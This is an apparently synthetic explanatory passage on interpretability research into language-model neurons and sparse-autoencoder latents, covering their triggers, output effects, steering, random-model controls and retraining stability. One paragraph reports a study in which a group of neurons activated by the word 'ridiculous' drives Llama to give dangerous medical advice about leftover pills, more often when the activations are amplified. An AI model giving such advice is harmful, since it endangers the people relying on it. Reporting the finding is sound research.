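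That case is a good example of an effect leading to a trigger, but it isn't typical. In 73% of the successful cases, the latent fired on a two-token prompt made up of the start-of-text marker and one token from the lists. A single token with no context is unusual input, and with 1,600 attempts per latent, some successes might have little to do with the description. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how many successes to expect without the description.

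### Firing before a word and making it less likely

A unit can even have the opposite effect from the one its firings suggest. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied the output weights of neurons in GPT-2 medium by the unembedding matrix, much as VocabProj does. They found prediction neurons, which promote a coherent set of tokens such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons, which make such a set less likely.

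The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year, so anyone who looked only at its firings would probably conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they correct for other neurons that promote years too strongly. The neurons' locations fit this explanation, since prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

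Other neurons act on attention heads instead of tokens. A neuron in layer 4 makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker contributes very little to a typical head's output, so shifting attention to it from other tokens nearly switches the head off. A list of the tokens the neuron promotes would not describe this effect.

### How an entropy neuron works

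The same study examined a neuron in the last layer that seemed to do almost nothing, although its weights were among the largest in the model. Its direct effect on the logits was more uniform than any other neuron's, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful.

Gurnee and colleagues found that forcing this neuron to higher values increased the entropy of the model's prediction,

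H = −Σ p log p

where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. They called it an entropy neuron. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how neurons of this kind operate.

In GPT-2 small, the unembedding converts a state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but it responds more strongly to some directions in that state than to others. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by the strength of this response, using singular value decomposition, and found that it drops almost to zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the last dozen or so directions, so they can write large values without directly changing any logit by much.

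They affect the prediction through the final LayerNorm, which comes between the last layer and the unembedding. Leaving out constants, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A large value in a direction that the unembedding does not read increases the state's standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides the whole state by a larger number. This shrinks the part that the unembedding reads, and all the differences between logits shrink by the same factor.

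For example, suppose that the readable part of the state has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds an unread part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the logits shrink to three-fifths of their former size. With only three possible next tokens, the result might look like this:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
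|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 94.7% | 3 | 82.3% |
| B | 2 | 4.7% | 1.2 | 13.6% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 4.1% |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. Its loss rises by 0.14 if A is correct and falls by 1.86 if C is correct. An entropy neuron can therefore hedge against confident mistakes.

### Ablating entropy neurons

To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average values on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the average size of the change in loss. This is a neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The share of the effect that depends on rescaling is

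1 − direct effect / total effect

Holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in a larger version of GPT-2 and in five other models. The share of the effect that depends on rescaling was about 80% in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where these neurons must also work in other ways.

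Neuron 2378 in GPT-2's last layer hedges the model's predictions. When the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", the neuron activates and limits the loss. Across many tokens, it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses on wrong ones.

Repeated text shows more clearly when the neuron fires. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. The model was much more confident during the second copy because it could predict each token from the first. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, which suggests the neuron had been holding the model's confidence down.

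The neuron's activation depends partly on induction heads, which detect repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the beginning of the text, the neuron's activation in the second copy fell almost to its level in the first copy. So a rule with variables, like the one for repeated sequences, might predict some of the neuron's firings. But that rule would suggest that the neuron helps the model continue the repetition, when it makes the model less sure of the continuation.

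VocabProj wouldn't reveal this either. It always returns the 50 highest-scoring tokens, even if the differences between tokens' scores are tiny, and a language model asked to find a theme in them may well find one.

### Common and rare tokens

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that act on every token according to how common it is. They represent frequency by the vector

vᵢ = log pᵢ − average of log p

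where pᵢ is the share of the training text made up by token i. Adding a multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, whatever the tokens mean. Subtracting it does the reverse.

To find neurons that work this way in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they ablated each neuron and then restored the part of the logits that lies along v. If l is the original list of logits and l′ is the list after ablation, the corrected logits are

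l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²) × v

For some neurons in the last layer, this correction undid much of the ablation's effect on the loss. These are called token-frequency neurons.

Neurons that shift a model's prediction towards the overall token frequencies can be useful when the model has little idea what comes next, because those frequencies are then a reasonable guess. One such neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies. A reader who saw a list of the promoted rare tokens would have trouble finding anything they had in common, since the pattern only emerges across the whole vocabulary.

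### Counting the tokens an ablation affects

If a unit has a clear effect on the output, one might expect ablating it to change only a few logits. Gao and colleagues measured this for latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They ablated one latent at a time, recorded the change in every token's logit at 16 positions from that point on, and subtracted the median change at each position. If d is the resulting list of changes, the effective number of changes is

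(Σ |d|)² / Σ d²

This measure of how many logits change equals k if k logits change by the same amount and the others don't change. Divided by the length of the list, the measure was between 10% and 14% for latents and about 60% for the individual numbers in the model's state, which is close to the 64% expected from random changes.

The effects of latents are therefore more concentrated than those of raw channels, but 10% of this list is still about 80,000 changes. N2G scores were higher for autoencoders with fewer active latents, whereas the effects of ablation were more concentrated when more latents were active, up to a point. An autoencoder whose latents are easy to describe by their triggers may therefore not have the latents with the most specific effects.

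A widespread effect can also be simple to describe. An entropy neuron, for example, multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the logits roughly follow a bell curve, the neuron would score about 64% on this measure, the same as random changes.

### Choosing latents for steering

The difference between triggers and effects matters when steering a model towards a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B one score for their triggers and another for their effects. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most according to a vocabulary projection like VocabProj. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on one of those tokens.

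For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value of P without amplification. A high score means that the latent really does promote the tokens that the projection lists.

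Two of their examples show how different latents can be:

| | Latent in layer 8 | Latent in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Effect of moderate steering | No text about "primary" | A sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| Effect of strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

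The first latent fires on "primary". Strong steering with it makes the model write "school", as if "primary" were the previous word. Someone who chose this latent because it fires on "primary" would therefore fail to make the model write that word.

In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and those in the layers between tended to score low on both. This doesn't show that token rules fit early latents and fail on late ones, because the input score only measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes. The unit for business competition would have an input score close to zero even if a list of business words predicted its firings well.

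Arad and colleagues then counted how many of the projected tokens appeared in steered text of up to 20 tokens. With all latents included, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some improvement was likely, since the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

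AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents by output score makes steering two to three times as effective, but this comparison uses the benchmark's published results for autoencoders:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
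| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection improves on the paper's own results without it by 86% in layer 20 and only 21% in layer 31. The rest must come from other differences in the steering method. Asking the model for the concept still works about twice as well as steering.

Choosing latents by their activations has similar problems when researchers use statistics instead of reading examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

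### Describing both sides automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built a system that describes the triggers and effects of neurons separately. They had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so they worked with neurons instead of latents. For a neuron with activation m, they estimate

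contribution of input token i to the neuron = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution of the neuron to output token j = m × ∂lⱼ/∂m

where xᵢ is the vector with which the model represents token i and lⱼ is the logit of token j. If the activation is 2 and each additional unit of activation would raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 to "Austin".

ADAG groups neurons with similar contributions, and language models describe what each group responds to and what it promotes. Another model then tries to predict the contributions from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups that help Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the capital of the state containing Dallas:

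| Description of | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the group responds to | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The expert did as well as the language model on triggers but worse on effects. The comparison favours the language model because it kept the best of 20 descriptions for each group. Still, the expert scored lower on effects than on triggers, which suggests that people find effects harder to describe. For the group related to states, the expert scored 0.933 on triggers and 0.477 on effects.

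In another example, the word that activates a group of neurons reveals little about their effect on the output. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a user complains about "ridiculous" advice and then asks about leftover pills, which sometimes leads the model to give dangerous medical advice. The word "ridiculous" activates a group of 23 neurons. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers normally, 12% with these neurons set to zero, and 90% with their activations doubled.

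### Steering harder than the model ever does

Forcing a unit to an extreme value may produce effects that never occur in normal use. To compute the output score, for example, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the strongest latent at that point in the text. They use the score only to choose latents, and they steer at a strength that balances the number of relevant tokens against fluency. The score predicts which latents work at that lower strength, but it doesn't show what a latent does without steering.

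Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to avoid extreme values by limiting how far steering could shift the model's next-token probabilities. They measured the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and set it to 0.25 and 0.5. When they used 0.5 and 1 instead, the test results were similar, but more of the texts broke down into repetitions such as "purchase purchase purchase".

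This limit keeps the text readable, but it doesn't keep the unit within its normal range. A unit with a weak effect must be changed much more than one with a strong effect to reach a distance of 0.25, so the test may give it an influence it never has in ordinary text. Two of the four forced values are also negative, and the latents in these autoencoders can only be zero or positive, so half of the steered texts for each latent come from values it can't take by itself.

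Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their entropy neuron. Forcing it to fixed values doesn't prove that the model uses it to express uncertainty, and sometimes a higher value lowered the entropy. Later ablations by Stolfo and colleagues answer much of this objection because they set neurons to their average values or only prevented them from rising above the average. ADAG also estimates contributions at the neuron's natural activation. But it treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, and if it does this to the final LayerNorm too, it will miss most of what entropy neurons do.

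A simple check on the unit that links business with war would be to ablate it in ordinary articles about tariffs. If "war" becomes less likely after "trade", the effect found by steering also occurs in normal use.

### Projections from early layers

Vocabulary projections apply the unembedding directly to a unit's direction, skipping the layers in between, but a unit in an early layer affects the output mostly through those layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

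Arad and colleagues reply that many early latents have coherent projections, even in the first two layers, and that the projected tokens often match the ones on which the latents fire. The projections therefore aren't random, but this match doesn't show that they describe the latents' effects, and the same latents have output scores close to zero. In an early layer, the projection may mostly reflect the token on which the latent fires, as with "primary".

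A low output score means only that amplifying the latent on one short opening didn't promote the projected tokens. The latent may still have an effect, and ADAG's measurements suggest how much the score could miss. In more than half of the cases that Arora and colleagues examined, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one the model predicted from. The German neuron in Pythia also works partly through later neurons, which respond to particular German sequences. TokenChange can pick up such indirect effects because it runs the whole model, but it averages them over random passages, so an effect that occurs only in German text could easily disappear.

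## Latents that no description fits

For some latents, even the triggers are hard to describe. Gao and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small whose N2G rule has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which means that nearly all of the rule's predictions are wrong and it misses nearly all of the latent's firings.

### A rule that is almost always wrong

This latent fires in texts full of digits, including a meal plan ("Meal 1 06h30 Oats"), a range of dates ("04Jul65 to 01Aug65") and a chat log that timestamps each message to the second. In a list of record numbers, it fires on "2600", the middle four digits of "00260076". Under the rule, it should fire on "0001" in a numbered web address, but it seems not to.

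Gao and colleagues don't say what the latent responds to. The examples suggest that it responds to numbers used as labels, such as times, dates and record numbers. If so, the rule failed because it was built from only 16 firings and could list very few of the 10,000 possible four-digit strings. GPT-2 also splits long numbers into tokens at places unrelated to their meaning, as "2600" shows. A short program that searches for the usual formats of times, dates and codes might do much better.

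Another candidate is a latent that Gao and colleagues found repeatedly when they trained different dictionaries on layer 8. It fires on about 20% of tokens, most strongly in repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers and records of chess games. Even a random rule for a latent that fires this often should have a precision of about 0.20. The rule for the digit latent has a precision well below that, so the digit latent is probably a different, rarer one.

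A recall of 0.06 can be well above chance for a rare latent. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active at each token, the average latent fires on 0.1% of tokens. If the digit latent fires about that often, its rule does 60 times better than guessing, perhaps only because it captures the latent's tendency to fire on digits. The recall is also uncertain, since it comes from at most 16 sampled firings and may depend on a single correct prediction.

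### What "noisy" can mean

The same text always gives such a latent the same activation, so calling it noisy can't mean that it fires at random. It could mean that the latent has no compact description in any format, whether token rules, prose or a computer program, so that the only way to predict its firings is to list them. It could also mean that when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values, no latent in the new dictionary points in nearly the same direction. Or it could mean that ablating the latent changes the model's predictions very little, or in ways that follow no pattern.

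Researchers can measure recurrence and effects fairly directly, but they can never fully establish that a latent has no compact description, because someone may still think of one. A latent can also be noisy in one of these senses but not the others.

### People find later latents harder too

A person who looks at a latent's firings can describe them in any words, so abstraction should be less of a problem for people than for token rules. But the share of attention latents in GPT-2 small that Kissane and colleagues could interpret also fell between the first layer and the last. These are their figures for every layer:

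| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 97% | 87% | 97% | 77% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 77% | 80% | 63% |

With only 30 latents per layer, the figures for individual layers are unreliable. Pooling the layers in groups of four gives 89%, 81% and 70%, and the drop from the first group to the last is too large for sampling error to explain.

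N2G scores also fall with depth, but the usual explanation, that deeper latents are more abstract, doesn't work as well here. A person can describe a latent that fires in scenes of mourning, whatever words the scenes contain. Kissane and colleagues also found that, among the latents that contribute most to each head, abstraction increased up to the middle layers and then tapered off. The last layer has one of the lowest figures even though its latents are not the most abstract.

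An unusual output role isn't an obvious explanation either, because Kissane and colleagues' display included the tokens each latent promotes. The remaining possibilities are that later dictionaries contain more latents without a clear pattern, or that the patterns are too complicated for a person to notice in a handful of examples. The percentages can't distinguish between these, and Kissane and colleagues warn that human judgement may be flawed.

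### Strong firings with a clear pattern, weak ones without

A latent can look much noisier than it is if its weak activations count as much as its strong ones. This is probably why N2G recall was higher for autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations.

Another latent that kept reappearing in the layer-8 dictionaries is an extreme example. It fires on about 30% of tokens. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token of a text and much lower at later tokens, where Gao and colleagues found no pattern. They suspect interference, meaning that the states of other tokens happen to overlap slightly with the direction for the first token.

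The rule "this is the first token" describes this latent's strong firings exactly. But the first token is only 1.6% of a 64-token text, while the latent fires on 30% of the tokens. If every firing counts, the rule's recall is 1.6/30, or about 0.05. That is as low as the recall of the digit latent's rule, although this latent has an obvious function.

Some of these dense latents also have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The partner fires less often and never seems interpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that it cancels stray activations of the denser latent and is a symptom of imperfect training. If so, no description of the text would fit the partner, but its role in correcting the other latent's errors would explain it completely. Sun and colleagues traced the density of such latents to the language model itself, so frequent firing alone is not a sign of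 bad training.

### Latents from models that have learned nothing

Even a successful description of a latent doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in texts. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals.

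Random models can produce describable latents because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose that the state at a token is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, with nearly all the z's equal to zero. If a layer multiplies this state by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the z's are the same, so an autoencoder can still find them. A real layer also has nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that these steps preserved the sparse structure and possibly strengthened it, though they don't claim to have identified the cause in full-sized models.

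In another test, each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so "cat" had a different vector every time it appeared. The descriptions then did little better than guessing. The latents in the random models therefore seem to depend on each token having a fixed vector, which would make them the simplest kind of word detector.

To measure how closely a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used the same entropy formula as for a model's predictions, but with p as the share of the latent's activation that falls on each token in its strongest examples. This entropy, H, is 0 if the latent responds to only one token and log 50, or about 3.9, if it responds equally to 50 tokens. In the trained models, the average H rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

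Token rules should therefore do well on many latents from random models, which have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues didn't test this. A low H suggests that a short list of tokens would have high recall, but the rule could still have low precision if the latent fails to activate on many other occurrences of those tokens.

A high H is also ambiguous, because a latent that fires on many different tokens may represent an idea with no fixed wording or may have no pattern at all. The latents for the constantly changing vectors had a consistently high H too, because no token could reliably activate them.

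### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders for the trained Gemma 2 2B model with versions whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions. Descriptions of the restricted latents predicted with 0.88 accuracy whether a text would activate them, versus 0.90 for ordinary latents and 0.50 for guessing. Editing the model's factual knowledge through the latents worked about equally well in both versions.

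The restriction still let training change each direction considerably. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could come from training. Training could also freely change the part that determines when each latent fires. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. So a latent's trigger isn't automatically describable, but a good description is little evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

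Another experiment tested whether autoencoders recover the right latents when these are known in advance. It used artificial states of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, to train four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents each. When all the directions were equally common, the top-k design, which keeps only the k largest activations, recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the top-k design recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

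Each artificial state was an exact sum of directions from the list, with no noise, yet most of the latents matched nothing on the list. Some of the latents that nobody can describe in real models may arise the same way, when the autoencoder combines several clear features into one unclear latent. The percentages may not carry over to real models, because the artificial directions occurred independently of each other and directions in a real model don't.

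### Training the dictionary again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether latents recur by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the latents one to one and counted a match as shared if the two latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that determine when they fire and in the directions they add. The shared fraction was 42% for a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M and 30% for one of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

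Latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but some with no close counterpart were easy to describe. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a test similar to the one Korznikov and colleagues used, although the latent's cosine similarity with its counterpart was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it doesn't show that such latents are common.

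Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did the same on a larger scale, training 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. They then had a language model describe the latents and counted certain words in the descriptions:

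| Word in the description | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

The latents that fail to recur are mostly triggered by fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, which token rules handle best. The stable latents more often respond to grammatical constructions and broader groups of meanings. Discarding every latent that a token rule couldn't reproduce would therefore probably remove many of the most stable latents and keep many of the least stable.

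Depth gives a similar result. In GPT-2, the share of stable latents rose from layer to layer. If later latents were harder to describe because they were noisier, one would expect them to recur less often. The human judgements concerned attention latents and an older autoencoder design, so this result doesn't directly contradict them. Some Pythia models don't follow the trend, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in the last layer than in the middle ones.

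The choice of autoencoder matters too. The older design, which penalises large activations instead of keeping only the k largest, had lower N2G recall but recurs far more reliably. These are some of the results that Gerasimov and colleagues report for GPT-2:

| Design | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
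| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The designs in the first two rows explain nearly the same amount of variance, so better accuracy doesn't account for the whole difference in stability. A researcher would choose top-k based on N2G scores but the older design based on recurrence.

### Why a latent may not recur

Some latents fail to recur because the autoencoder was trained on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a close match in that dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. But the quality of automatic descriptions didn't consistently improve with more data, and in several settings it was higher with less. So a dictionary's descriptions can be as good as usual even when almost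 none of its latents would appear in another run.

More data only partly solves the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell at first and then levelled off at around 8%.

They attribute much of the remainder to ambiguity. Suppose that part of the model's state varies within a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three latents at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. Every latent is then 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other autoencoder, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as recurring. But both autoencoders correctly describe the same plane.

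Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. In GPT-2, the researchers found that the directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary largely span the same region as those in another.

That region is quite large, though. By their measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole state, or around 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768, so two regions of that size will overlap a good deal in any case. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that ambiguity explains every unstable latent.

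Retraining is still a useful complement to describing latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. The drop is a little surprising if latents in random models mostly detect single tokens, since the same tokens are available in every run. The two findings come from different model families, so it isn't clear whether they describe the same kind of latent.

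### Latents with little effect

Unstable latents also seem to affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the autoencoder's copy of the state and let GPT-2 continue from what was left. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, which should more than make up for the difference (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%). Removing the stable latents still damaged the predictions much more.

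A clear trigger doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small fills in the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. Some latents fired much more strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits from a typical 3.73, which reduces the odds from about 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Ablating fifteen such latents at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

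Among these latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents' firing patterns could stay the same while their effects became much weaker. The evidence covers only one task and 16 names, but these latents come close to having a perfect description and no consistent effect. Other parts of the model probably carry the same information, so ablating a latent can have a small effect even if the model uses it.

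### Several triggers in one latent

A polysemantic latent may have no single description even though each of its triggers is simple. Suppose a latent has ten unrelated triggers, each responsible for a tenth of its firings. A perfect rule for one trigger has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. Combining the perfect rules for all ten triggers raises the F1 to 1.

One can look for hidden triggers by sorting a latent's firings into groups of similar contexts and describing each group separately. It is hard to know how many groups to use. If a latent has 500 recorded firings, 500 groups of one firing each would have perfect descriptions, but those descriptions would not help predict new firings. Each added group should therefore improve the score on text not used in the sorting, and there should be far fewer groups than firings.

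Splitting may also show that one of the groups is uninteresting. For example, the latent for the first token would split into a group with an exact rule and a much larger group of weak firings with no pattern. The share of the latent's total activation in each group would then be more informative than a single F1 score.

### Seven tests on two invented latents

These findings suggest an order for investigating a latent with a poor token rule. The first four tests give it a better chance of having a description, and the last three check whether the description and the latent mean anything. In the table, two invented latents, A and B, both start with an F1 of 0.20:

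| Test | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: token rule from 16 firings | F1 0.20 | F1 0.20 |
| 1. More examples: token rule from 2,000 firings | F1 0.31 | F1 0.23 |
| 2. Strong firings only | F1 0.38 | F1 0.25 |
| 3. Splitting: a separate rule for each group of contexts | F1 0.54 | F1 0.26 |
| 4. Richer description, in prose | F1 0.86 | F1 0.28 |
| 5. Best fit of the same description to a latent from a random model | F1 0.93 for one group, 0.10 for the other | F1 0.27 |
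| 6. Retraining: dictionaries in which the latent recurs | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 7. Ablation: average rise in loss where the latent fires | 0.06 | 0.001 |

More examples help with latent A because its triggers vary, and leaving out weak firings also helps a little. The firings can then be split into two groups. About a third are on the tags that close sections of a web page, which a short list of tokens covers. The rest are on items such as "Thursday" in "Monday, Tuesday, Thursday" and "6" in "3, 4, 6". The description "an item that comes after a gap in a sequence" predicts these firings, but no list of tokens does, because "Thursday" doesn't activate the latent when it follows "Wednesday". Changing only the earlier text would also make sense here, as in the comparison of German and English passages.

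In the random-model control, one latent fits the description of the web tags almost perfectly, so that half of latent A's behaviour is no evidence of learning. No latent in the control fits the description of the gaps. Latent A also recurs in nearly every new dictionary, and ablating it makes the model worse at predicting how such sequences continue. Latent A is structured, and its original score was low because a token rule was the wrong way to describe it.

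The fit for latent B hardly improves at any stage. The best description, "short words in formal writing", fits a latent from the random model just as well. Latent B never recurs, and ablating it has no more effect than removing a random direction of the same size.

Before calling latent B noise, one should check whether it belongs to a region that recurs. In a state with 768 dimensions, a region of 200 dimensions contains on average 26% of the squared length of a random direction (200/768). If the 200 dimensions that best cover the unstable latents of a new dictionary contain 70% of latent B's squared length, latent B is probably one of several ways to divide up something real. If they contain 27%, about the same as for a random direction, latent B is noise in all three senses, as far as anyone can tell.

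Other results would need different labels. If latent B had recurred in nine dictionaries and ablating it had raised the loss, it would be a latent that nobody has yet managed to describe. If latent A had failed to recur, it would resemble the latent for Supreme Court citations, which has a good description but depends on a particular training run.

Running seven tests also gives a latent several chances to look meaningful by luck. Munigety recommends writing down beforehand what result would count as success, and each new description must be tested on new text. A latent is least likely to pass the retraining and ablation tests by chance, because neither depends on how inventive the description writer is. These two tests also take a lot of compute to run on a whole dictionary, which is a reason to try the less demanding tests first.
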